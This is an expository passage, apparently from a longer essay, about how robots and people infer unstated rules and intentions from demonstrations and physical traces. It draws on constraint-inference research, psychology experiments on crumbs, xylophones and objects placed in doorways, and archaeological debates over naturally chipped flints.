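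In a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden area, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden squares. Four demonstrations showed which squares were safe and left 256 possibilities. Considering the more efficient paths the demonstrator had not taken reduced these to three. No further task could have distinguished between those three, because every more efficient path through one of the two doubtful squares also went through another square that might be forbidden.

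Chou and colleagues prove that a learner can be certain only about a forbidden area's outer shell, which is at most one step thick. Any path to the middle has to cross the shell first, so the shell alone is enough to explain why nobody took it. Even parts of the shell can be impossible to learn. If demonstrators prefer shorter paths, someone walking straight along the edge of a flowerbed is already on the shortest one, so they had no shorter path through the bed to reject. These gaps in its knowledge may not matter to a robot on wheels, but they would to one that lowers crates from above.

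The argument also relies on the demonstrator choosing well. For human driving in a simulator, Chou and colleagues treated a path as certainly unsafe only if it scored at least 10% better than the one the person drove, and gave paths with a smaller advantage a lower probability of being unsafe.

Writing down the dynamics is often impractical, so Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn them from the demonstrations. Their method makes small random changes to the demonstrator's actions and keeps the variants with higher predicted reward. They prove that every variant it keeps breaks the constraint if the demonstration was optimal and the predictions are exact.

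In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas inferred by the new method overlapped the true ones with an average score of 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. Two existing methods, which also had recordings that could include violations, scored 0.425 and 0.379. On five simulated robots, the new method had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than the existing method that did better in the mazes, but its task reward was lower on three of the robots.

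Zhang and colleagues list two limitations that matter for the courtyard. First, the method assumes a known reward, so it could mistake watering pots for obeying a rule. Second, its predictions depend on how accurate the learned dynamics are away from the demonstrations. If nobody has stepped on the centre slab, the robot has no data on what happens there. It may predict an easy crossing and, because Alice never crosses there, wrongly infer a rule when the real obstacle is a hole.

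A robot can sometimes check for itself. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) deals with mechanisms such as sliding and hinged joints, where one recorded movement can fit several kinds of joint. Its robot chooses the exploratory movements that would best tell them apart. In the courtyard, the robot could prod the slab with a stick, but it should not test for a rule by walking across, because that would break any such rule.

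### Ten goals in one maze

Watching Alice do other things in the courtyard helps test whether she just has no interest in the centre. If she also goes round the centre when carrying rubbish from the top edge to the bottom, the pots are a less plausible reason for her route. If she starts in the bottom left corner and walks along the bottom row, the robot can drop its false constraint on that row.

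In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls but received a penalty for every step inside them, so the walls were rules rather than physical limits. The learner knew the goal of each of ten tasks and saw expert demonstrations, but it was not told where the walls were.

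The algorithm alternates between training a policy for each task to maximize reward under the current constraint and changing the constraint to penalize whatever those policies do that the experts don't. With demonstrations of only one task, it learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks, but with demonstrations of all ten it recovered roughly the right maze. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking the highest value at each point, did not work, because demonstrations of one task don't show that a corridor used only in other tasks is safe.

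A learner can use demonstrations of several tasks to tell a shared limit from a lack of interest. But it can't tell whether that limit is a rule or a physical one unless it also knows what was physically possible, because the experts would have taken the same routes if the walls had been solid. The learner in this experiment did know, because it could train its policies in a maze without walls.

Observing several demonstrators can help in a similar way. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer shared constraints and individual preferences from experts who pursue different objectives. If Alice waters pots and her brother only wants to reach the gate, a slab they both avoid is more likely to be off limits or impassable. But people in the same house may follow different rules. If Alice enters a study that her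 guests keep out of, a method that infers only shared constraints could miss the guests' rule.

### A heavy trolley and a glass cabinet

The robot may also infer a limit that is partly a rule and partly physics. Suppose a heavy delivery trolley works in a room with a glass cabinet, and the owner's only rule is that nothing may hit the cabinet. At 2 metres per second, the trolley needs 4 metres to stop, so a careful operator never drives it towards the cabinet at that speed from less than 4 metres away. A robot that studies the recordings will find no examples of such combinations of position and speed, though the owner does not object to most of them.

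Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that this happens in general. The failure set contains the states in which something has already gone wrong, such as a collision. The backward reachable tube also contains every state from which failure is inevitable, given the machine's dynamics and the worst disturbances it might meet. An expert who avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, since entering it leads to failure, and avoiding the tube means avoiding the failure set, since the tube includes it. The best policies are therefore exactly the same in both cases, and an observer can't tell from any number of safe demonstrations which set the expert was avoiding.

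Qadri and colleagues then work out which set the learner recovers. It compares how often an unconstrained policy and the expert visit each state s:

c(s) = ln(visits by the unconstrained policy / visits by the expert)

The ratio is infinite at any state the expert never visits, so the learner marks that state as forbidden. The proof assumes that the expert's behaviour is random enough to reach every safe state sometimes. Under that assumption, the forbidden states are exactly the backward reachable tube. If the expert's behaviour is less varied, the learner may also forbid safe states that the expert had no reason to visit. The forbidden set can then mix states avoided because of a rule, a physical limit or a lack of interest.

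They tested this with two simulated cars that had to avoid a circular obstacle. One was agile, and the other had less than half its range of control over speed and turning. The demonstrations came from about 200 start and goal positions. For each car, the learned constraint resembled the tube they had calculated directly. The tube was larger for the less agile car, and for the agile car it nearly matched the obstacle itself. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers often used agile systems, which gave the impression that the method recovers the true constraint.

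Applying the learned constraint to another machine can therefore make that machine too cautious. Suppose a light robot can stop from 2 metres per second in 1 metre. Under the trolley's constraint, it will not approach the cabinet at that speed anywhere between 1 and 4 metres away, though it could do so safely. The constraint is spurious for this robot because it reflects the limits of the trolley's brakes.

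Transferring the constraint the other way, from the light robot to the trolley, is safer than it looks if the trolley plans with a correct model of its own brakes. It will then calculate that it has to start braking at 4 metres. If it only checks whether its present state is forbidden, it will detect the problem at 1 metre, when it can no longer stop. However, Qadri and colleagues show that a machine that plans ahead can become overcautious when it inherits a constraint from one that is only moderately agile, because it adds its own margin to the other machine's.

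As future work, they propose collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, learning a constraint from each and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. With the trolley and the light robot, this would reduce the 4-metre margin to 1 metre. The result can't be tighter than the constraint learned from the most agile machine, since that machine's tube lies inside all the others.

Results for reward functions are stronger. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that demonstrations from two experts with sufficiently different dynamics can guarantee a reward that transfers to any dynamics. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds algorithms for choosing which dynamics to observe, with guarantees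 on how many demonstrations they need. A hard constraint is probably more difficult to isolate because the expert's probability of breaking it is zero under any dynamics. A reward gives the learner more information because it also affects how often the expert picks each permitted option.

RLSP stores rules as penalties in the reward function, such as its negative weight on broken vases. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a penalty inferred in one environment may be too small to enforce the rule in another. Suppose an unsafe path earns a reward of 2, a safe one earns 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe path is enough to explain this choice. If the paths earn 2.5 and 0.5 in a new environment, the unsafe path is still worth 1 after the penalty, so an agent maximizing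 reward would take it.

The experiments compared learned penalties with hard constraints in four small grids. Between learning and transfer, the chance of a random move doubled from 5% to 10%, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. The learned penalties led to unsafe policies in the new grids, while the hard constraints kept violations close to zero. The bound on the data needed is higher for hard constraints, by a factor of 100 if the learner discounts future rewards by 10% per step.

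The two findings support different conclusions. A hard constraint can't be outweighed, which is what the owner wants for the cabinet, but it also makes the trolley's stopping distance permanent. In Yue and colleagues' grids the true constraint stayed in the same place and the dynamics changed only slightly, so the experiment doesn't test a move from a trolley to a light robot. It would be better to store the cabinet as a hard constraint and let each machine calculate its own margin, but the robot would first have to separate the cabinet from the margin.

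### Rules that nobody was tempted to break

In Scobee and Sastry's grid, their algorithm missed a real rule against moving diagonally up and to the left. The demonstrators were travelling from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, so they would rarely have made that move even if it had been allowed. The algorithm did not infer the rule because the move's absence from 100 demonstrations was unsurprising.

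Suppose a tortoise is hibernating under the leaves in a dead-end corner beside Alice's courtyard. She would be upset if anyone stepped there, but she has no reason to go there herself. Her crossings of the courtyard therefore don't show whether the corner is off limits, just as they didn't for the vase she never walked past. A planner that finds no constraint on the corner will treat it as free to use, and a robot might put its charging dock there because it is out of the way.

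Kim and colleagues give a condition for identifying a constraint exactly. The learner needs as many independent expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and each expert must be able to get more reward by breaking the constraint. With nine slabs and four moves, that means 36 policies. They consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker result, that violations stay low on average if the learner has seen enough tasks and new tasks come from the same distribution. Halving the error in this guarantee takes about four times as many tasks.

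So a missed rule does little harm as long as the robot has the same incentives as the people it watched. A household robot's incentives often differ, because it may fit under furniture, carry loads that people would not or do jobs that nobody did before. Tests in new surroundings can expose some missed rules. For example, *ILCL* (2025) transferred its learned constraints to 18 new, randomly generated environments and trained new policies there. Such a test finds a missing rule only if the robot has an incentive to break it in the new environment.

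The robot can also seek out the missing evidence. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) selects demonstrations that would be informative about the constraint, so the robot might ask Alice to show it how she would fetch something from the corner. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has the robot ask a person which of several trajectories they prefer. In its kitchen test, a robot arm held a knife near a cat and a stove, and the demonstrations left one requirement unclear, such as how far to stay from the cat. After ten targeted questions, the arm kept clear of both and pointed the knife away from the cat. Some less targeted questions failed to recover the missing clearance. The researchers already knew that the cat and the stove might matter, but a robot that has never heard of the tortoise would not know to ask about the leaves.

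## Xylophones, crumbs and blocked doorways: how people read human traces

If Alice laid a bamboo cane across the corner where the tortoise is hibernating, most visitors would keep off the leaves without knowing what was under them. The cane would work because visitors assume somebody put it there for a reason, not because it physically stops them. People make such inferences every day without training, and psychologists have studied how they do it.

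Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) divide the task of reading human traces into three steps: detecting that someone was there, reconstructing what they did, and explaining why they did it. They argue that people do this by combining what they know about how objects behave with what they know about how minds guide actions. A trace can show what someone did even if they didn't mean to leave it, as when crumbs under a table show that someone has been eating there.

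### Fred and the billiard ball

When people find things in order, they often assume that somebody arranged them, and even infants seem to expect this. *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023) describes an experiment in which 12-month-olds watched a ball appear to turn a messy pile of blocks into neat columns. The infants looked longer, which psychologists take as a sign of surprise, when the ball had no eyes or other signs of life.

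There are two main explanations for this. People may simply associate order with other people, because they so often see them tidying and stacking. Or they may reason about causes, and infer that a person was involved when nothing else they know of would have produced the order. If they reason about causes, they should be less likely to infer a person when they know of a mechanism that produced the order, whereas association alone should make them think of a person anyway.

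Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, tested this with an animated staircase whose steps were the bars of a xylophone. Sixty online participants first watched a mallet play the bars, so they could see which step made each note. They then learned that a pipe at the top could release either a billiard ball, which would roll down, or a cartoon character called Fred, who moved by himself. A curtain hid the stairs and five notes played. Participants rated what had come out of the pipe on a scale from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).

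On one staircase, the notes went down with the steps, so a rolling ball would play a descending scale. On the other, the bars were in scrambled order, so the ball would play a scrambled tune. Every participant heard three tunes on each staircase, and the table gives the average ratings.

| Tune behind the curtain | Bars in descending order | Bars in scrambled order |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
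| Scrambled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The descending scale sounded the same on both staircases, but participants thought Fred had played it when a rolling ball couldn't have, and favoured the ball when rolling alone would produce it. The scrambled notes gave the opposite pattern, so participants took disorder as a sign of Fred on the staircase with descending bars. A simple link between order and agents can't explain either reversal. A rolling ball could not play the ascending scale on either staircase, and participants rated it almost the same on both.

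To check whether order still had some influence of its own, Schachner and Kim compared the two tunes that the ball could not have played on the descending bars. Forty other people had judged the ascending scale more orderly than the scrambled notes, so if order mattered in itself, the ascending scale should have pointed more strongly to Fred. It received a lower rating instead, 0.82 against 1.20, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The comparison found no sign of an effect of order, though a sample of 60 could miss a small one.

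The ratings matched causal reasoning better in direction than in strength. Five notes can be played in 120 orders. Suppose Fred plays a descending scale 30% of the time and any particular scrambled tune 0.3% of the time, while the ball always plays the tune set by its staircase. A descending scale on descending bars then favours the ball by only about 3 to 1. A matching scrambled tune on scrambled bars favours it by more than 300 to 1, because Fred would hardly ever play that tune. Yet participants were slightly less sure that the ball had played the tune in the second case.

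They may have found the scrambled tune harder to remember. The researchers excluded 34 other people, 24 of whom had failed questions such as which step played the highest note. The results therefore apply to people who understood how the staircase worked.

For a household robot, this means neatness alone is poor evidence of a deliberate arrangement. Books on a tightly packed shelf stand upright whether or not anyone wants them that way.

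### Crooked towers and falling blocks

People may also use quicker cues. Human hands are imprecise, and Lopez-Brau proposes that small errors in an otherwise orderly object attract attention because they are typical of human work. In one experiment, 200 people had three quarters of a second to look for a particular kind of tower in a display of seven or nine. They were better at finding a slightly crooked tower among straight ones than a straight tower among crooked ones. Their average sensitivity, a score based on correct detections and false alarms, was 2.94 for crooked towers and 2.29 for straight ones. They were also faster with crooked towers, taking 0.83 seconds compared with 0.90 for straight ones.

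When Lopez-Brau separated the blocks so that they no longer looked like towers, the advantage in sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.27. This suggests that the advantage arises only partly because crooked things are easier to spot. A second experiment with another 200 people and a different control gave similar results.

But these experiments measured how well people found the towers, and nobody asked participants who had built them. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner cite more direct evidence that people think overly perfect objects are more likely to be factory-made than handmade. Even so, a feature can show that a person made something without the person having wanted that feature. A crooked pile of plates shows that a person stacked them, but the crookedness is a by-product.

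A slower way to detect people is to work out whether a scene could have arisen without them. *Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that does this with a physics engine, the kind of software that calculates how objects fall and collide in video games. In the experiment, described in Lopez-Brau's dissertation, blocks fall into a cardboard box through a funnel at the top, and a person can reach through a hole in the side to move them. The 160 participants saw 34 arrangements of one to three blocks and rated how likely it was that a person had moved any of them.

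The model drops the blocks 10,000 times and compares each result with the picture. It pairs the simulated blocks with the real ones in the way that matches best, and gives each pair a closeness score that falls from 1 towards 0 as their positions move apart. Then

P(scene | physics) ≈ average closeness of the paired blocks, over all simulations

The score allows sideways differences but almost no difference in height, so a block on top of another doesn't match one lying beside it. If physics alone is unlikely to have produced the scene, a person probably moved something.

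The model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at r = 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. A stack of blocks far from the funnel made people suspect that someone had intervened. Their judgments also depended on the blocks' weight and the box's height, which the final arrangement did not show. Three blocks lying some way from the funnel seemed more likely to have fallen there if they were light and the box was tall, presumably because they would have bounced further. These effects were small, but each participant saw only one weight and one height, so nobody could compare different weights or heights.

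This model estimates how likely the scene is without a person but not how likely it is with one, so it covers only half of the likelihood ratio in the odds form of Bayes' rule. That is enough for the box, where someone might have put the blocks anywhere, but it would not be enough in a house. A person almost certainly caused a teaspoon to end up behind a radiator, but it is hard to imagine anyone wanting it there. To tell deliberate arrangements from by-products, a robot also needs a model of what people do and what they leave behind.

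### Crumbs between the door and the corner

*Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) develops such a model for the second step, reconstructing what someone did. Participants saw a room plan on a 7-by-7 grid, with three possible goals in the corners, a small pile of cookie crumbs and up to three doors. Some rooms also had inner walls. Participants judged which door someone had come in by and which corner they were heading for.

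The model considers every path the person might have taken:

P(door, goal | scene) ∝ P(door, goal) × Σ P(scene | path) × P(path | door, goal)

The last factor describes how people pursue goals. It comes from a Boltzmann-rational model with very little randomness, so the person nearly always takes one of the shortest paths. P(scene | path) describes how actions leave traces. In the model, the person is equally likely to drop the crumbs anywhere along the path, so this probability is 1 divided by the path's length if the crumbs lie on it, and 0 otherwise.

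Suppose a room has one door and three corners that are equally likely goals, with only one shortest path to each. The crumbs lie on both the 5-square path to corner A and the 9-square path to corner C, but not on the path to B. The model rules out B and compares 1/5 with 1/9, which makes A 64% likely and C 36%. A is more likely because someone on a shorter path is more likely to drop the crumbs on any given square of it.

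In the first experiment, 40 people judged 23 rooms, and the model's predictions correlated with their average answers at r = 0.94. The researchers also trained a statistical model on people's own answers, using only surface features such as the distance from the crumbs to each corner. Its correlation was 0.49, so people were doing more than picking the nearest corner. Lopez-Brau reports another test where 160 people also saw which doors or corners the person had chosen on nine earlier visits. Participants combined this information with the crumbs much as the model did (r = 0.91).

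Lopez-Brau and colleagues then asked another 40 people to draw the path they thought the person had taken. The model explained the drawings far better than a model of random wandering, though people drew roundabout paths more often than it predicted. The doors and corners in the drawings also matched the first group's ratings well (r = 0.89). This supports the idea that people work out what happened before they judge the goal, although the drawing task required them to work out what happened.

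In a harder version, participants saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been in the room. The fit fell to r = 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 0.91. Participants differed most from the model when one answer was only somewhat more likely than the other.

Both this model and RLSP add up possible pasts, but RLSP could mistake a by-product for something Alice wanted, as it did with the missing battery. In the crumb model, the person gets a reward only for reaching a corner. Her aim determines her path, and her path determines where crumbs can fall, so the model would never infer that she likes crumbs, however many there were.

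However, the researchers decided in advance that crumbs were a by-product, and participants understood this. Many household objects are harder to classify. People put shoes away on a mat, but they also kick them off on their way to the kitchen.

A robot could compare how well accident and purpose each explain where Alice's shoes are. Suppose the route from her front door to her kitchen covers ten squares, one of which has the shoe mat on it. If she kicks her shoes off without thinking, they are equally likely to land on any of the ten. If she puts them away on purpose, they end up on the mat with probability 0.6 and on a particular square in the middle of the hall with probability 0.001. Shoes on the mat therefore favour purpose by 6 to 1, while shoes on that square in the hall favour accident by 100 to 1. If the shoes are behind the sofa, which is not on any route, somebody must have made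 a special trip to put them there, unless a dog moved them.

The experiments leave out much of what makes traces in real rooms hard to interpret. Participants knew that someone had been in the room and had gone straight from a door to one of three goals. At home, people wander, change their minds and leave crumbs that mix with other people's.

### Open drawers and missing grains of rice

Once an observer knows what someone did, the third step is to explain why. Lopez-Brau describes a burglary in which thieves opened drawers and cabinets all over the house but took only one valuable object. Their route shows which drawers they opened, but to explain that route, an observer has to infer that the thieves knew the object was in the house but not where.

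Children can make similar inferences. In *The Signature of All Things* (2020), 35 children aged four to six saw pictures of pairs of dressers with different drawers open and matched the dressers to what the person who opened the drawers was thinking. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report that children can tell from such pictures whether someone was searching or just playing, and how sure that person was of where to look. A robot that could do the same would not treat open drawers as an arrangement to preserve, and might close them and offer to help look.

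Missing traces can be informative too. *What happened here?* (Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger, 2021) found that when children interpret the absence of a trace, they consider how hard it would be to hide. Lopez-Brau's dissertation illustrates the idea with upside-down cups. Someone who lifts a cup full of rice will probably leave some grains on the table, but they can lift a cup containing a few large rocks and put it back without leaving a trace.

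Suppose lifting the cup of rice leaves grains 95% of the time. A clean table is then 20 times more likely if nobody lifted the cup than if somebody did. If lifting the cup of rocks leaves a mark only 5% of the time, the ratio is 1.05, and a clean table is almost no evidence that nobody lifted it. Like the clean table in the rice case, an unbroken layer of dust around an ornament shows that nobody has picked the ornament up since the dust settled, though Alice may still be fond of it.

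People also consider whether someone's circumstances explain what they made. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe experiments in which people judged whether one person had copied another's design. Two identical designs were stronger evidence of copying if they were inefficient, since people who want an efficient design may well arrive at the same one independently. The evidence was weaker if an obstacle made the same odd shape efficient, just as a pillar is weaker evidence of its owner's taste if she may not have been able to remove it.

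People may even be able to tell which choices will be informative before seeing them. In Hurwitz and Schachner's *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects*, participants wanted to learn about a stranger who had chosen one object from each of two sets. Without seeing either choice, they had to decide which would tell them more. A robot with time for only one question faces a similar decision.

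An observer who understands both objects and other minds may still be unable to read traces if they can't connect the two. Lopez-Brau cites research on vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators. The monkeys failed to infer from a python's tracks that it was in a bush, or from a gazelle carcass in a tree that a leopard was near, even after seeing the predator and its traces together.

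### A chair in the doorway

People sometimes arrange objects so that others will interpret them. A hat on a chair can mean that the seat is taken, and in South Boston a plastic chair in a parking space can mean that someone shovelled the snow out of it and wants to keep it. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner point out that such objects don't physically block anyone. They work only because people infer that somebody placed them there to communicate.

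Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals*, model this as an exchange between two people who never meet. One of them moves objects to influence which door the other will take. If the second person sees the objects only as obstacles, the value of each door is

reward − cost of getting through

If the second person also thinks about who put the objects there, it becomes

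reward − cost + φ × P(the other person wants me to take this door)

where φ is how much the second person wants to cooperate. They estimate the probability by asking what wishes would have made moving the objects worth the effort.

Suppose door B is worth three units more to a visitor than door A, and each boulder in front of B lowers B's value by one unit. If the visitor treats the boulders only as obstacles, it takes four to make A the better choice. Suppose instead that the visitor has a φ of 10 and infers from a single boulder that the owner is 90% likely to want people to use A. Door A is then worth 9 and door B is worth 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, so one boulder is enough to make A the better choice.

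People seem to reason in a similar way. In an experiment in Lopez-Brau's dissertation, 80 participants saw maps of a farm where the farmer had put boulders in front of the pomegranates to protect them from hikers. Half were told that hikers would think the boulders were natural. These participants thought that a farmer who placed more boulders expected hikers to want the pomegranates more. The other half were told that hikers would know the farmer had placed the boulders. They took a single boulder as a sign that the farmer expected hikers to cooperate.

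The model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.97, while a version that ignored the effort required of the hikers correlated at 0.29. The boulders were the same for both groups, but they were a physical limit in one story and a request in the other.

Several experiments then replaced the farm with pictures of doors. Most used objects with no established meaning as signals, such as a plant, a chair or a pile of cinderblocks. The researchers tested people in the United States and the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. The table gives the percentage of participants who thought they should stay out.

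| Participants | Object | In the doorway | Beside the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 US adults | Everyday | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| 133 Tsimane' adults | Everyday | 85.7% | 30.1% |
| 60 US adults | Traffic cone, construction tape or stanchion | 100% | 93.3% |

Most people in both countries took an everyday object in the doorway to mean "keep out", although they could easily have got past it. When the object was beside the door, it had no clear meaning for the Americans, whose answers (60%) were not statistically different from chance, and most Tsimane' thought they were welcome to enter. The position of a traffic cone made little difference, since people already knew what it meant.

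People can also learn new signals quickly. In another experiment, people first saw an object in a doorway and then a door with only a picture on it. If the picture showed the same object, 67.5% thought they should avoid the door, compared with 43.8% if it showed a different one.

These results show that people can interpret a signal once they know it is one, but they are weaker evidence of how people recognize one. The Americans in the first row learned that someone wanted them either to take the door or to avoid it. In another experiment, which came closer to testing recognition, 80 people saw the same object in one doorway and beside another. When asked where someone was trying to tell them something, 72.5% picked the blocked door, but the question already implied that someone was trying to communicate.

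Lopez-Brau acknowledges that the model assumes objects were placed deliberately. An empty paper bag, a ball or a dropped wallet in front of the same door would mean nothing, though it might block the way as much as a plant. The model also treats a plastic cup and an expensive water bottle on a table alike, whereas people would probably take the cup for rubbish and the bottle for a sign that someone will return.

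Such barriers are a particular problem for a robot that judges obstacles by how hard they are to pass. It would push aside a broom that Alice had propped across a doorway, missing a constraint that any visitor would have understood. A robot that treated every object in a doorway as a message would infer a false constraint from a football. A physics engine could help distinguish the two cases, because balls often roll into doorways by themselves, while a broom is unlikely to end up leaning diagonally across one by chance. It would not help with the cup and the bottle, which are equally easy to put down, so the robot has to know what people usually do with them.

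### Seeing design where there is none

People often see design where there is none. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner mention a theory that humans are innately too quick to detect agents. According to this theory, people infer an agent even when they can't clearly explain what they see, which can lead them to believe in supernatural agents.

Schachner and Kim attribute the same mistakes to a lack of knowledge. People infer an agent when they wrongly believe that nothing else could have produced the order. Someone who doesn't fully understand natural selection, for instance, may think only a designer could explain a complex animal.

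The xylophone experiment supports this second explanation, because people stopped crediting Fred with the descending scale when they knew how the ball could have played it. But the test was easy, since participants had just seen how the staircase worked and had only two possible causes to consider. Schachner and Kim leave open whether people reason as well when the possible causes are less clear. The experiment shows that knowing the mechanism can prevent over-attribution, but not that people usually know enough to avoid it.

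In a house, a robot's more common error is probably to assume that somebody wanted things the way they are. Nearly everything in a kitchen is where it is because of something a person did, so the robot will usually be right to assume human involvement, but the person may not have wanted the result. The xylophone and falling-block experiments don't test for this error, since participants only had to decide whether an agent was involved.

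An example with invented numbers shows how missing knowledge can lead a robot to mistake a natural pattern for a deliberate one. A ring of mushrooms appears on Alice's lawn, and the robot starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that somebody planted mushrooms there. If somebody did, the probability of a ring is 0.1. The robot doesn't know how mushrooms spread, so it puts the probability of a natural ring at 0.00001. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10,000, and the odds become 10 to 1 that the ring is deliberate. But some fungi grow outwards from a centre and form rings naturally. If the robot knew this and put the probability of a natural ring at 0.01, the ratio would be 10 and the odds would be 1 to 100.

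The robot can protect itself to some extent even if it knows nothing about fungi. Schachner and Kim suggest that people unsure of a cause could average over several possible ones, weighted by how plausible each is. The robot could include a cause it hasn't thought of. Suppose it allows a 1% chance that some unknown natural process produces rings 10% of the time. The probability of a natural ring is then about 0.001, the ratio is about 100, and the odds that somebody planted the ring are only 1 to 10. The robot would still have some reason to ask Alice before mowing the lawn.

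## Chipped stones: how archaeologists separate tools from natural breakage

A robot that doesn't know how fungi spread may think a gardener planted a natural ring of mushrooms. In the nineteenth century, some archaeologists similarly mistook naturally chipped flints for tools, because nobody had studied how often natural forces chip stone. Untrained people interpret crumbs and open drawers fairly well, but broken stones are harder, and archaeologists have been developing tests to tell tools from natural breakage for more than a century.

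A sharp blow near the edge of a flint sends a curved crack through the stone and detaches a thin flake. This process, called conchoidal fracture, leaves a bulge on the flake just below the point of impact and a matching hollow, or scar, on the parent stone. Early toolmakers made flakes by striking one stone with another, but a rock falling off a cliff can also produce them.

### Chipped flints from Kent

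Eoliths, or "dawn stones", are chipped flints that look as if a person had worked them, but most archaeologists now consider them natural. According to the University of Kent's *Benjamin Harrison, 1837-1921*, collectors took them as evidence that people lived in Europe more than 1.8 million years ago. Harrison collected them near Ightham in Kent, and in 1892 the geologist Joseph Prestwich read a paper on them to the Anthropological Institute. The dispute that followed lasted many years before it faded, according to *The Riddle of the Old Stones*.

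The French archaeologist Marcellin Boule was the first to argue this, according to *Type*, the Museum of Stone Tools' catalogue entry on eoliths. In 1905 he described flints from a cement works near Mantes, where machines churned chalk containing flints in water. The flints knocked against one another and came out chipped much like eoliths. Samuel Hazzledine Warren then experimented with pressure, which flints undergo when gravel beds sink and shift, and compared his results with naturally broken flints in the field.

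Boule and Warren raised the estimated probability that flints would chip this way without anyone intending it. They couldn't say by how much, because no workshop can reproduce what moving gravel does to millions of flints over thousands of years. The number of flints matters a great deal. If one broken flint in a million looks like a tool by chance, a gravel bed with 20 million broken flints will contain about 20 such pieces, and a collector who keeps only those will have what looks convincingly like a set of tools.

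More recent experiments suggest that natural flakes are common. Eren, Lycett and colleagues review several of them in *What can lithics tell us about hominin technology's 'primordial soup'?* (2025). In one, handlers led two elephants 50 times over a bed of 4,300 pebbles and cobbles, which produced 94 flakes longer than a centimetre and chipped 228 of the stones. In another, three donkeys and a mare trod on flint and quartzite, leaving 15 complete flakes and five cores (stones from which flakes have come off). Frost works more slowly. It shattered one of 400 stones in five years. That is too little data to establish a reliable rate, but if the rate held, about 39% of the stones would shatter within 1,000 years.

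Archaeologists can also compare how weathered the scars on a stone are. A toolmaker strikes off a row of flakes in one sitting, so the scars should be equally weathered, while natural chipping can continue for centuries and leave fresh scars beside old ones. A robot could use dust in the same way, since an even layer on a row of ornaments suggests somebody set them out at about the same time.

### Counting obtuse angles

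In 1939 the archaeologist A. S. Barnes proposed a test for whole collections of stones. He measured the angle between each scar and the striking platform, the surface that received the blow. Someone working by hand looks for an acute edge, because a blow there detaches a flake easily. Moving gravel presses on whichever edge it meets and can force chips off steep edges too. Barnes judged a collection to be probably human work if no more than 25% of its angles were 90° or more.

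Some invented figures illustrate why a collection can be informative when a single stone is not. Suppose that 10% of a toolmaker's scars have obtuse angles and 50% of natural scars do. One acute scar then favours the toolmaker by only 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1. If k scars out of n are obtuse, the likelihood ratio is

(0.1 / 0.5)ᵏ × (0.9 / 0.5)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With 15 obtuse angles out of 100, the ratio is about 160 billion to 1 in favour of the toolmaker. The ratio is 1 to 1 when about 27% of the angles are obtuse, close to Barnes's threshold.

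That huge ratio depends on each scar being independent evidence. A boulder that crushes one flint may leave ten scars with similar angles, and counting them as ten separate observations overstates the evidence.

Selective collecting can distort the result more. Suppose each stone in a natural gravel has one scar, and half of the scars have obtuse angles. A collector keeps every stone with an acute scar but only a quarter of the others, because they look less like tools. Only 20% of the scars in the collection are obtuse, so it passes Barnes's test even though all the stones broke naturally. Archaeologists therefore need to know how someone gathered a collection before they measure it.

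The same reasoning applies to a kitchen shelf. If one jar has its label facing forwards, that could easily be chance. If each jar could face any of four ways, 20 jars would all face forwards by chance less than once in a trillion times. Somebody's actions almost certainly explain the pattern, but Alice may hold jars by the back when she puts them down, without caring which way they face.

### Flakes that monkeys leave behind

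Studies of monkeys show that stone flakes resembling early human work can be made by accident. Bearded capuchins in Brazil's Serra da Capivara National Park pound stones against other stones embedded in the ground. *Wild monkeys flake stone tools* (Proffitt, Luncz and colleagues, 2016) reports that the capuchins break stones deliberately but make sharp flakes unintentionally. The team examined 111 fragmented stones, and about half of the flakes had the conchoidal fractures typical of early human work, according to the University of Oxford. Nobody has seen the capuchins use the flakes. They lick the surface of the embedded stone, perhaps to get mineral dust (Scientific American, *Monkeys Make Stone "Tools" That Bear a Striking Resemblance to Early Human Artifacts*).

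Long-tailed macaques in Thailand make stone flakes by accident when they crack oil palm nuts. They put a nut on a stone anvil and hit it with another stone, and a blow that misses the nut can knock off a flake. Proffitt, Reeves and colleagues (2023), in *Wild macaques challenge the origin of intentional tool production*, collected 1,119 pieces of stone from 40 nut-cracking sites, including 219 flakes (133 of them complete) and 27 hammerstones with clear flake scars. About 100 hours of camera footage recorded the macaques' behavior, and nobody has seen them use the flakes as tools.

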